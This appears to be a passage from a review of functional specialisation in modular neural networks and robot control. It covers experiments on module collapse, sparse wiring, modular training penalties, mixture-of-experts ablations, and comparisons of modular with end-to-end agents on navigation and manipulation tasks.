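A "cerebellar" module or an "avoid" controller helps an engineer only if it does what its name suggests and no other part does the same work. This property is called functional specialisation. Hardly anyone has measured it in a robot, but several groups have in small networks. They designed the tasks themselves, so they knew beforehand what a correct division of labour would look like.

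### Learning a division of labour

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built tasks out of rules. In the simplest version, a network receives two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c for the rule that applies. The right answer is

y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. If rule 1 adds the numbers, and rule 2 doubles the first and subtracts the second, the inputs 3 and 4 give 7 under rule 1 and 2 under rule 2. In other versions, the network has to search a list and combine what it finds, or update a running state by a rule that can change at every step. Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules, so a perfect division of labour was always possible.

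They compared four designs:

- The monolithic network is one large network that receives the numbers and the rule label.
- In the modular network, each module uses those same inputs to produce an answer and a confidence score. The output is the average answer, weighted by confidence.
- The rule-guided network is similar, but its weights depend only on the rule label.
- In the assigned network, the researchers fix the weights so that each rule always uses its own module.

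Modules can divide the work badly in two ways. In collapse, some modules do little or nothing and others cover several rules. In poor specialisation, several modules contribute to the same rule. One collapse score is 1 − R × p_min, where R is the number of modules and p_min is the least used module's share of the work. One specialisation score is 1 − I / log R, where I is the mutual information between the rule and the active module, or how much knowing the rule reduces uncertainty about which module is active. Both scores run from 0 (ideal) to 1. The following examples show the scores for four modules and four equally common rules.

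| How the modules divide the work | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module handles two rules, two handle one each, one is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The assigned network did best in most comparisons. The modular network generally beat the monolithic one, but often only slightly, and with few rules the monolithic network did about as well or better. As the number of rules grew, collapse got worse and specialisation weakened, even though a good division of labour improved performance most on tasks with many rules. The rule-guided network divided the work slightly better than the modular one but had the same problems.

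The modular networks were capable of the perfect division of labour, but training failed to find it. Training only reduces the error of the final answer, and many imperfect divisions give fairly good answers. Mittal and colleagues suggest adding constraints, such as a penalty that balances the load between modules. This would prevent collapse, but the second row of the table shows that perfectly balanced modules may not specialise at all. Mittal and colleagues also used generic training settings, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

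A robot's task doesn't come with labels showing which rule applies, so designers can rarely assign a module to each rule. OK-Robot's separately trained networks are close to assigned modules, while NeuroVLA's jointly trained parts are more like the networks in which Mittal and colleagues found collapse.

### How separate two modules must be

Designers who copy the brain's layout often give an agent regions with many connections inside them and few between them. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Béna and Goodman tested whether this layout makes the regions specialise. They extended the work in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025).

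Their network has two modules, and each receives an image of a different handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network must name one of them, and otherwise it must name the other. Each module can do its part by recognising its own digit and sending the other module a single bit, for odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually exist. A standard measure of how separate the wiring is, Q, then equals

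Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is 0 when every neuron connects to every other, and 0.5 when nothing connects the modules.

The specialisation score is (M_own − M_other) / (M_own + M_other), where M_own measures how strongly a module's activity or weights relate to its own digit and M_other measures how strongly they relate to the other digit. If a readout identifies the module's own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time, the score is 0.5.

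The 2021 experiments used three versions of M. The first used a new readout trained to name each digit from a module's output. The second searched for the 5% of weights most useful for naming each digit and counted how many were in each module. The third measured how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit kept its value and the other changed.

By the readout and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49. With 100 neurons in each module, that is fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. By the weight measure, specialisation rose gradually from the start, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4, or roughly 1,100 connections. At a Q of 0.35, which might seem quite modular, all three measures showed little or no specialisation. Specialisation increased with separation by every measure, but the measures differed about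 tenfold in how few connections it required.

In the 2025 experiments with modules of 25 neurons, Béna and Goodman replaced the weight measure with a form of ablation, which means disabling a part to see what changes. They trained a readout to name digits from both modules' activity, then masked one module. All three measures followed similar trends, and specialisation was still weak at Q values above 0.4. The ablation result is weaker evidence than it may seem because the measure recorded only how masking affected the new readout's answers, not how it would affect the network's own.

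The 2021 experiments also exposed a problem with probes. When Béna and Goodman trained a full readout on a module, it named digits very well even if the module's recurrent weights were random and untrained. The module's activity still contained the image, and the readout did the recognising. The test revealed something about what the module had learned only when they passed its output through a bottleneck of five neurons. Researchers who find an object's identity by probing a robot's "object" module should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy.

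Specialisation depended on more than wiring. The modules specialised less when the two digits tended to be equal, since recognising one then gave information about the other. They specialised more when the inputs came from different sets of letters. When both modules received both images, specialisation depended mainly on module size and appeared when a module became too small to recognise both digits by itself. Large robot policies have plenty of spare capacity, and their sensors often carry overlapping information, so I expect their modules to specialise less unless something else in the training forces them to. These experiments are too small to establish that.

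Specialisation also changed from moment to moment. When the modules had many connections between them, it dropped as soon as they began to communicate. If only one digit had appeared so far, the module meant for the other digit began to represent the one that had appeared. A module's label can therefore become inaccurate half a second into a movement, or be accurate only while all the sensors are working.

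### Charging for long connections

Other researchers let modules form during training and then find out what they do. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, the basis for the wiring penalty that Soligo and colleagues applied to neurons placed on a plane. In the original version, the charge for each connection is proportional to its length and weight:

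total loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of d|w| over all connections + sum of y|b| over all neurons)

Here d is a connection's length, w is its weight, b is a neuron's bias (a constant added to its input), y is the spacing between layers, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. A connection with weight 0.5 and length 3 adds 1.5 to the sum.

Every 200 steps or so, the method also tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer. If a swap shortens that connection from 3 to 1, its penalty falls to 0.5. The method makes a swap only if it lowers the total penalty. Each neuron keeps its connections when it moves, so the network still computes the same function. Ordinary training changes weights only a little at a time, so without swaps, two neurons that work together can get stuck at opposite ends of a layer.

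On small tasks, the structure of the resulting networks was often visible in a plain drawing. One network learned two formulas at once, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, and split into two separate parts, each connected only to the inputs it needed. Another learned the distance formula √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), and in one of its layers a single active neuron closely tracked the quantity under the square root. In both cases, Liu and colleagues knew the right structure in advance and could see that the network had found it.

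A third network learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. A drawing of the network showed three parallel modules, which Liu and colleagues describe as voting. In a simple majority vote, two correct modules would still win without the third. But removing a single module cut accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. These drops suggest that each module supplied only part of the evidence and that none could do the job alone. An engineer therefore couldn't switch one off and rely on the others, even though they look separate in the drawing.

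The drawings also depend on chance. Adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights visibly changed the wiring near the output, although the modules stayed in mostly the same places. Different random seeds produced more varied layouts. An engineer who has labelled the modules of one trained network would therefore have to recheck the labels after retraining it.

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether this training method helps software find the neurons behind a particular ability. The networks recognised handwritten digits, and one of the abilities was detecting circles. The software copied activity, one neuron at a time, from a run on an 8 into a run on a 3, which has a similar shape but no closed loops. The neurons that moved the output towards 8 were kept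 as a small circuit. Nainani then measured how much this circuit's output differed from the whole network's.

For circles, the gap was 1.27 with brain-inspired training, 2.34 with a standard sparsity penalty that ignores distance, and 8.94 with no penalty. For straight lines, it was 1.33, 1.38 and 7.12. Most of the improvement came from having fewer strong connections, and for straight lines the brain-inspired part added almost nothing. The gap also depends on the overall size of a network's outputs, which a penalty on weights may shrink, so part of the advantage over the unpenalized network may not reflect a better circuit. The search was hardly any faster, at 93.8 seconds against 95.4 for circles. Nainani also warns that training a network to be this sparse may leave neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, which would be hard to interpret even if there were few of them.

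The logarithm in Soligo and colleagues' penalty makes the penalty smaller for one strong connection than for several weak ones with the same total weight. Under the original penalty, two weights of size 1 are penalized as much as one weight of size 2 over the same distance. With the logarithm and a distance of 1, the penalty is 1.39 for the two small weights and 1.10 for the large one, which pushes training more strongly towards removing connections altogether.

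They also automated the search for modules, so nobody had to judge them by eye. A standard algorithm first groups neurons that have stronger connections to each other than chance would predict. It tended to split one module into several, one for each layer, so they added a second grouping based on which neurons are active together. The program then merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises the sum of two scores. One is isolation, the share of a group's total connection strength that comes from connections inside the group rather than into or out of it. The other is how well the groups based on wiring match the groups based on activity.

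In a task where the agent had to reach the right key, disabling one module cut up and down moves by 95%, and the number of successes per failure among these moves fell from 37 to nine. When the researchers reversed the signs of the module's parameters, there were 103 failures for every success. This shows that the parameters help determine which way the agent goes, which someone would need to know before using the module to steer.

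Soligo and colleagues' network for the video game Pong formed only one module, but its sparse wiring showed that it relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. It did so because the opponent in training always followed the ball. Against an opponent that played differently, the agent would have lost this clue to where the ball was. The researchers removed the paddle's position from the inputs and retrained the agent, and its performance fell only slightly. I find this the most persuasive example in the study because reading the network led to a specific prediction of failure and a simple fix.

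### Noise between the boss and the body parts

A designer can also base the modules on the robot's body. In *MeMo* (Tjandrasuwita, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an expert divides a simulated robot into parts such as legs and body segments. Each part has a worker module that controls its joints, and workers for the same type of part share one set of weights. A boss module reads the state of the whole robot and sends each worker a signal. Besides this signal, each worker receives only readings from its own joints.

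This arrangement doesn't settle how much work each module does. The boss could calculate every joint command itself and leave the workers to pass the commands on. To discourage this, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues add random noise to the boss's signal while the modules learn to imitate an expert controller. Training minimizes the average of

(W(B(s) + η) − F(s))²

where s is the robot's state, B is the boss, W is the worker, η is the noise and F is the expert controller.

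If a high-level module sends separate commands to five motors that push one lever, noise in each command disturbs the motion. The motion is steadier if a low-level module coordinates the motors and responds mainly to one feature of the high-level signal, such as the desired angle of the lever. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues checked this on a six-legged robot by measuring how much the low-level modules' outputs changed as the high-level signal moved in each possible direction. After training with noise, a few directions had most of the effect, whereas after training without it, most directions had about as much effect as the strongest one.

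The researchers then moved the trained workers from a 6-legged to a 12-legged robot and trained a new boss. Learning took about half as much experience as with the best competing method, and the final controller was better. Workers trained without the noise were much less useful, even for training a new boss on the same robot.

The expert chooses the body parts in advance, so the noise doesn't discover them. The label "leg" is accurate only in the sense that the module controls one leg's joints and no others. The meaning of the boss's signal is still unknown. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues call the networks more interpretable because the modules correspond to physical parts, but they did not test whether anyone could explain or predict the robot's behaviour better. Their work does make such a test easier, because the signal has only a few influential directions. An engineer could push the signal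 along each one, much as activation steering does in larger policies, and see whether the leg lifts higher or steps sooner.

It is also unclear what makes modules for similar body parts take on different roles. *Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (2026) describes earlier work in which controllers with different training objectives tended to take on complementary jobs, one reaching and the other holding a position. It raises the question of whether different objectives are enough, or whether each hand also needs repeated experience of the same job.

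### Experts in large models

The nearest thing to modules in many large networks is a mixture of experts. Some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of the input to a few of them. Nobody assigns the experts jobs, but researchers often record afterwards when each expert is active to see whether it has a particular job.

*Expertise need not monopolize* (2025) measured expert activity in a vision-language-action model (VLA). One expert was more active when the robot positioned itself over a target and when it opened its gripper, and the pattern recurred across tasks. The paper interprets these patterns as evidence of "meaningful behavioral primitives", but an expert can be active during a movement without being needed for it.

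*Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains the router to treat similar skills alike. It describes its evidence that the experts specialise as qualitative. Its robots succeeded in 95.7% of simulated tasks with three experts in each layer, 95.8% with six and 95.0% with eight, so success rates are unlikely to show whether the experts have distinct jobs.

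The most careful large-scale test used a language model, not a robot. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model. They used routing records to pick six families of 16 experts that seemed to handle Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They wrote down these guesses before disabling any experts, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

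To count as a module, a family had to pass two tests. Disabling it had to raise the model's prediction error on the family's own subject more than disabling 16 random experts did, and the rise on any other subject it was compared with could be at most a third as large as the rise on its own. The table gives these rises in nats per token. The stricter verdict also allows for sampling error.

| Family | Harm to its own subject | Threshold from random experts | Worst harm elsewhere | Simple verdict | Strict verdict |
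|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | Module | Module |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | Module, barely | Not a module |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | Not a module | Not a module |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Module | Not a module |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | Not a module, barely | Not a module |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Not a module | Not a module |

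Five of the six families mattered for their own subjects, so the routing records were of some use, but only the Arabic family was clearly separate. The Spanish family looked separate on one collection of texts, but on another, removing it also harmed Arabic. The mathematics family looked separate when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to correct solutions. But when they had the model solve problems, removing the family lowered scores by 16 points in mathematics and 11 points on a general test. These scores are rough because the tests had only 25 and 80 questions, but they suggest that mathematics and general reasoning rely on some of the same parts of the model.

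Salomone and colleagues also ran their method on another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and recovered the separate groups that earlier researchers had reported, so the method can find modules where they exist. They warn against using one model to estimate how common modules are. Robots may differ too, since grasping and walking need different motors, whereas language models produce both mathematics and code as text. Still, the result is a good reason not to label a VLA's experts from activity plots alone.

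### Checking a module's label

Guo and colleagues showed that NeuroVLA's cerebellar module smooths movement, but an engineer would also need to know whether disabling it changes anything else, such as which object the robot picks.

The comparison should include disabling other parts of similar size, chosen at random. Damage to almost any part of a network may make movement jerkier, so the module's label is justified only if disabling it has a clearly larger effect. The engineer also has to decide beforehand how to compare different kinds of effects. Salomone and colleagues could require a ratio of three to one because they measured every effect in the same units, but jerk and wrong-object errors have no common unit. One option is to divide each change by that measure's normal variation between runs.

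Disabling one module at a time can fail to show that another part of the agent does the same job. If two parts both smooth movement, disabling either one may change little, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Disabling both together would reveal the overlap. An agent with many parts has too many combinations to test, so the engineer would have to start with parts whose activity carries similar information.

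To learn how a module's signal controls the robot, an engineer should predict the effect of a specific change to the signal, then make the change and check the prediction. Disabling the module isn't enough. Soligo and colleagues' sign reversals are a crude version of the prediction test. For the cerebellar module, the engineer might halve the correction it applies after a bump and predict that the robot will withdraw less. A correct prediction would support both the module's label and the use of its signal to control the robot.

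The tests should cover more than one set of scenes and use more than one measure of success, because the conclusions about the Spanish and mathematics families changed when the texts or the measure changed. They should also cover different moments in a movement and situations where a sensor fails. Since small changes in the starting weights can rearrange modules, the engineer should repeat the main tests whenever the network is retrained. These tests don't require understanding how a module works inside, but they take far more effort than reading its label on a diagram.

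### What the constraints cost

A network can keep separate jobs without performing worse. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, the network whose modules were assigned jobs usually performed best and learned fastest, and in *MeMo* the division between boss and workers sped up later training. The drops in performance appear when researchers use penalties or leave out connections to make modules form.

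| Constraint | Task | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-inspired modular training | Recognising digits | Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0% |
| Brain-inspired modular training | Three sets of formulas | Error rose by about 1.3, 8 and 11 times, but stayed small |
| Soligo and colleagues' version | Avoiding obstacles on a flat grid | Return fell by 11.4% |
| Soligo and colleagues' version | Avoiding obstacles in three dimensions | Return fell by 12.5% |
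| Soligo and colleagues' version | Reaching the right key | Return fell by 0.8% |

Liu and colleagues describe their losses as slight, which is fair for digits and for most uses of the formulas. The losses on the obstacle tasks are harder to accept because return there was the same as the success rate, so the modular agents failed noticeably more often. Béna and Goodman found a similar trade-off. As they added connections between the modules, accuracy rose and specialisation fell.

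Soligo and colleagues' method lengthened training by 17%, and Nainani found that swapping neurons raised memory use in training by about half. But Soligo and colleagues' method also cut the final networks' parameters by around 90% or more, so they need less computing to run and there is less to inspect.

The average loss can also obscure which of the network's abilities have declined. As Soligo and colleagues strengthened the penalty in the obstacle tasks, the networks relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles. The penalty applied to connections to the obstacle inputs as much as to any others, and the agent could often reach the goal without them. In a robot that works near people, a designer would have to exempt those connections from the penalty or test collisions separately, since the simpler network might be easier to interpret partly because it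 uses less information about obstacles.

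## Direct trials of modular against end-to-end agents

Several groups have given a modular agent and an end-to-end policy the same task and compared how often each succeeded. Most of these trials were not designed to measure interpretability, controllability or predictability. Some still provide evidence on one of the three, because the researchers traced failures to their causes, replaced a part, or changed an instruction and recorded what happened.

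### Finding a couch in six homes

*Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2019) was an early comparison in simulation. Each agent received the distance and direction to a goal in an unfamiliar building. One agent had separate modules for mapping, localization, planning and movement, and the other was a single trained network. With a depth camera, the modular agent did much better in cluttered rooms, where the network sometimes headed straight for the goal and ran into obstacles. The network did better with colour images alone, and in a bare corridor where the modular agent lost track of its position. Because the network was hard to interpret, Mishkin and colleagues also built a version with a map-like layer.

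*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared modular and end-to-end agents in real homes. A small wheeled robot started in a home it had never been in and had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, TV or bed. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 30 degrees or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the right kind of object, using at most 200 steps and with no more than 20 collisions. Three agents each made 60 runs across six homes.

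The modular agent uses a pretrained network to outline objects in the camera image and a depth sensor to place them on a map of 5-centimetre squares. Every 25 steps, a learned policy uses the map to pick a place to explore, and a conventional planner works out the path. The classical agent is the same except that it always explores the nearest unknown area. The end-to-end policy turns the camera image, depth reading and object outlines directly into the next move at each step. It learned from 80,000 human demonstrations in simulation.

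| Agent | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end, best version in simulation | 77% | 0 of 10 runs in one home |
| End-to-end, version sent to all six homes | 48% | 23% |

The drop from 77% to 23% that Gervet and colleagues report for the end-to-end policy compares two different versions of it. They tried four versions in one home and chose the one that did best there, which had the lowest score in simulation. That version fell from 48% to 23%, which is still a large drop. The modular agent's 81% in simulation includes a manual correction. The simulator counted 67% of its runs as successes, and the researchers added those in which it had reached a suitable but unlabelled object. They list this correction only for the modular agent, so the simulated scores may not be strictly comparable.

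The modular agent transferred well because its exploration policy receives only a map, and a map of a simulated bedroom looks much like a map of a real one. The images themselves differ much more. When an outlining network trained on simulated images was given real ones, its score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 0.45 to 0.10. The end-to-end agent's 23% is a poor guide to current end-to-end policies because it comes from a single 2022 design trained only on simulated images, whereas VLAs such as RT-1 learned from real robots.

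The analysis of failures is evidence about interpretability, which the success rates don't measure. In simulation, Gervet and colleagues tested what caused the modular agent's failures. With its own outlines, the agent succeeded in 733 of 1,093 runs. With correct outlines, it succeeded in 843, so 110 failures came from the outlining network. Allowing 2,000 steps instead of 500 eliminated another 33 failures, which they classed as failures of exploration. They sorted the remaining 217 by hand and attributed 157 to missing labels and 60 to the agent getting stuck in narrow passages, often because of flaws in the scanned building. This is a proper test of an explanation because they removed a suspected cause and checked whether the behaviour changed.

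In real homes, the modular agent failed six times, for quite different reasons than in simulation. Five failures came from the depth sensor, which sometimes closed off a doorway on the map or misread a mirror or TV screen, and one came from poor exploration. The outlining network had caused the most failures in simulation but caused none here, so an engineer who relied on the simulator would have improved the wrong part. The absence of outlining failures may have been partly luck, because the same network caused three of the classical agent's 12 failures in real homes.

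Gervet and colleagues could describe only what the robot did under the end-to-end policy. It often saw the object but failed to stop, or kept returning to the same places. They suggest that it lacked long-term memory and an understanding of the scene, but they had no map or exploration goal to check. In the modular agent, they could swap in a better network for outlining objects. Doing this in the end-to-end agent required training a new policy, because the rest of the policy had adapted to the old network's output. This is decent evidence that the modular agent was easier to diagnose and repair.

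### Towers of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared a symbolic planner with a VLA on a task with exact rules. A simulated robot arm had to move a tower of blocks from the left platform to the right, one block at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one.

The modular agent uses a planner written for PDDL, a standard language in which each action has preconditions and effects. For instance, moving the blue block onto the red one requires that nothing is on top of either block. The planner finds a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. A detector locates the blocks in the camera images, and small trained policies carry out each action.

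Duggan and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the VLA π0. One received the same instruction throughout, "Play Towers of Hanoi", and the other received a correct instruction for each step, such as which block to pick up or where to put it.

| Task | Planner with learned skills | VLA with one instruction | VLA with step-by-step instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 60% |
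| Three-block tower | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block tower, absent from training | 78% | 0% | 0% |

A solver inferred the planner's rules, meaning the preconditions and effects of each action, from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves. These demonstrations contained only permitted transitions, and they came with a record of which arrangement led to which other and a human label for each transition. At test time, a user specified the start and goal arrangements. The VLAs had 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games, but had to learn the rules from images, movements and instructions. The planner therefore needed less data partly because people had already divided that data into meaningful steps.

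The gap on three blocks probably has more to do with handling blocks than with planning. The game takes seven moves, so a robot that completes each move 87% of the time would finish about 0.87⁷, or 38%, of games even if it always knew the right move. The VLA finished 34%. This calculation treats the moves as independent, which is only roughly true because most failures came early. Duggan and colleagues also attribute the failures mainly to inaccurate movements. For the four-block game, which takes 15 moves, the same calculation gives 12%, but the VLA never finished.

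The VLA that received each step provides the most useful result for controllability. At the start of the four-block game, it was told to pick up the top block and put it on the middle platform. Instead, it appeared to carry the block towards the right platform, which is the opening move with three blocks. The block reached the middle platform only because the robot accidentally dropped it on the way past. As in the cup experiments, the robot had learned what usually happened in a scene, and a different instruction did not override it. The planner solved most of the four-block games after a user gave it the new start and goal.

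This comparison tested one VLA on one task that suits a planner unusually well. Duggan and colleagues also kept a default setting in the VLA's training software that was meant for a different format of movement data, though they report that turning it off did not change the overall pattern. The modular agent was also faster, taking 6.3 seconds to move a block compared with 13.8 for the VLA with one instruction, and it trained in 34 minutes compared with about 40 hours for the VLA.

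Duggan and colleagues describe symbolic methods as interpretable but do not test whether people can use the plan to explain or predict failures. An engineer could see from the plan which block the robot was going to move, but if the robot dropped it, the engineer would still have to investigate a trained policy.

### Plans that people can read

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses planning rules to restrict what a language model can choose. The agent first explores a simulated home. A vision-language model looks for the objects the task requires, and a separate program records facts such as "the apple is in the fridge" once it has enough evidence.

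The agent then plans with a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, in the plan. The agent sets the probability to zero for any continuation that would describe an impossible action. For example, if it has to put an apple in a closed fridge, it cannot write "put the apple in the fridge" until the plan includes opening the fridge. A search compares the possible plans and favours those that come closer to the goal.

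Albinhassan and colleagues compared this agent with vision-language models that chose each action directly from the latest image. The table shows success rates in two household simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| With planning rules, Qwen3.5 4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| With planning rules, Qwen3.5 27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
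| Direct, Qwen3.5 4B | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Direct, Qwen3.5 27B | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct, Gemini-3-Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |

These differences are large, but the direct models were general-purpose and had no training on the tasks, while the agent with planning rules also had a description of what every action requires and changes. All the agents chose actions such as "open the fridge", and the simulator carried out the movements. The trial therefore compares two ways of choosing actions and provides little evidence about VLAs that control a robot's joints. It measures how many images and how much generated text the agents used, rather than how long they took. The planning agent typically needed four to six images per task, compared with 13 to 34 for direct models of the same size.

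Albinhassan and colleagues traced each failure to the earliest stage that prevented success. Across the three model sizes they tested, the planning agent failed in an average of 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 5.5% of ALFWorld tasks. All of the VirtualHome failures and most of the ALFWorld failures happened during exploration. In a typical case, the model missed a fork that blended into the tabletop, so the plan left it out. An engineer would know to improve the agent's vision rather than its planner.

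The same method gave less specific results for the direct models. In ALFWorld, 48.8% of their tasks fell into the category "goal not reached", which includes looping, running out of steps and stopping too early. These labels describe how a run ended but don't explain why the model chose those actions.

An operator can also prevent the agent from planning an action by removing it from the planning rules, however high a probability the language model assigns to it. This guarantee depends on the agent identifying objects correctly, since a rule against heating metal would not help if the agent mistook a metal bowl for a ceramic one. It also covers only the plan, so a robot could still knock something over while carrying out a permitted action.

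In the ALFWorld tests with the 27B model, the agent succeeded 32.3% of the time with the rules but no search, 29.2% with the search but no rules, and 95.5% with both. In VirtualHome, either one was nearly enough by itself. Measuring each part separately in ALFWorld would therefore badly underestimate their combined effect.

### A plan display that is often early

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, the agent acts on the plan that people read. A VLA with an added readable plan may not act on that plan. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added a plan to an existing VLA and measured how well the plan matched the robot's progress.

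The agent splits an instruction such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer and close it" into three stages: pick up the bowl, place it in the drawer and close the drawer. A pointer marks the current stage, and the VLA receives both the full instruction and the current stage. The pointer advances only when a trained classifier judges that the stage is complete. For some stages, a simple condition must also be met. For example, the gripper must be holding something before the pointer can leave "pick up".

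With five demonstrations per task, the agent succeeded in 76.5% of tasks on the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 71.2% for the original VLA. On a real arm, it succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and the original in 40. This is a closer comparison than most because both agents share an underlying network. However, the new agent also practised in simulation after learning from demonstrations, and its success rate on a set of long tasks rose from 28.2% to 40.6% after this practice. The original VLA averaged 29.5% on these tasks, with a standard deviation of 25.6 points between training runs, so the size of the new agent's advantage is uncertain.

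The test of the pointer is more relevant to interpretability. When the pointer advanced, the simulator confirmed the completed stage within the next three chunks of movement in 68.2% of cases, compared with 23.2% without the gripper rule. Even with the rule, the display was wrong or well ahead of the robot almost a third of the time, so someone who read "close the drawer" could not safely assume that the bowl was inside.

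The plan also had little influence on what the robot did. When Zhu and colleagues removed the plan and pointer during execution, success on the long tasks fell only from 40.6% to 38.0%. Training with separate stages may have helped much more than having the plan during execution. To find out whether the pointer can be used to control the robot, an engineer would need a different test, such as moving the pointer to another stage and checking whether the robot follows.

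### Language models with robot tools

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Mind2Act World, which compares current end-to-end policies with general-purpose models that operate a robot through tools. The tool-using models view camera images and request a gripper position, and conventional software moves the arms there. They can also wait or retrieve an earlier image. An engineer can read every request, but the reasons for it are inside a very large network.

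The benchmark has 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Ten mainly test memory, ten test precise or well-timed movement, and ten require both, with the result of one action determining what to do next. The table gives success rates for all three tool users and the three end-to-end policies that scored highest in at least one group.

| System | Memory | Movement | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with tools | 52.7% | 39.0% | 12.0% |
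| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with tools | 11.0% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Gemini-4-Argon with tools | 4.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| InternW0, end-to-end | 5.4% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| π0.5, end-to-end | 3.5% | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| X-VLA, end-to-end | 1.0% | 19.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6 Astra did best by a wide margin. The other two models used the same tools but did no better overall than several of the end-to-end policies, so dividing the agent into a decision-maker and a motion planner does not explain Astra's lead.

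The conditions also favoured the tool users in some ways. The simulator paused while a model computed its next action, so an object on a conveyor belt stayed still in the meantime. Tool users also had four times as much simulated time. The end-to-end policies respond within a fraction of a second, which could affect whether a real robot catches a moving object. However, they had trained on 4,500 demonstrations of the tasks, while the tool users had no such training. Huang and colleagues rank the two groups separately.

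They also built a system that diagnoses failures from the record of each run. It uses fixed rules and a language model to attribute each failure to reasoning, movement or the combination of the two. Because it works from this record, it can assess an end-to-end policy as easily as a modular agent. For example, it can detect that a robot forgot which ingredient to add. Finding the cause inside the policy would still require probes and interventions.

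### Tracing errors without knowing the design

A modular agent may be easy for its builders to diagnose but hard for other people. In *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction*, Sun, Carlson and colleagues (2022) tested whether people who knew nothing about an agent's design could find the module responsible for an error.

Their agent moves and builds in a simulated world of blocks. One trained module converts a written command into a small program, and another finds the objects that the command mentions. Paid online workers gave the agent their own commands, watched the result, and then answered questions about whether it had done the task, understood the command and recognised the right objects. To help them judge its understanding, the interface showed how the agent had interpreted the command.

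In 2,403 cases, workers blamed the language module and other workers then wrote out the correct interpretation. The blame was correct in 2,138 of these cases (89%). Known language errors occurred in only about 27% of all valid commands, so the workers did far better than chance. But they caught only an estimated 43% of language errors, so the absence of a report was poor evidence that the module had worked.

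This is one of the few direct measurements of how accurately people can locate a fault inside an agent. It doesn't show that people would do worse with an end-to-end policy, because Sun and colleagues did not test one. They also cut the cost of finding each language error by 71% without changing the agent's architecture, by shortening the instructions, requiring an answer after each command, redesigning the screen and paying bonuses.

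Sun and colleagues used the corrections to retrain the language module, and later did the same for vision. Both modules improved on the new kinds of command and object that workers had introduced, but got worse on the original test data. Further training on the original data recovered nearly all of the lost performance while keeping some of the improvement. The modular design clearly helps with control here, because retraining the language module cannot alter the vision module's weights. It can still disrupt other things the language module does.

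### Forecasting what the agent will do

None of these trials had people predict what each kind of agent would do next. The steering study by Wang and colleagues did, but it compared only small networks with one another.

Gervet and colleagues tested whether a simulator could predict how agents perform in a real home. They scanned one of the six homes and ran the same ten tasks in the digital copy and the real home. They report that the two sets of outcomes had a correlation of 0.7 for the modular agent and 0.6 for the end-to-end version that they sent to all six homes. These figures may not be correlations, because the researchers also report 0.2 and 0.3 for two policies that never succeeded in the real home, and a correlation can't be calculated when one set of outcomes never varies. For five of the six agents tested, the figure could instead be the share of tasks with the same outcome in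 both places.

If those are the figures, the simulator correctly predicted seven of the modular agent's ten results, while always predicting success would have been right nine times. For the end-to-end policy, the simulator was right six times, while always predicting failure would have been right seven times. With ten tasks, these differences mean little, but they show why a forecasting study needs a simple guess as a comparison. The modular agent's results were easy to forecast without looking at its map, because it nearly always succeeded.

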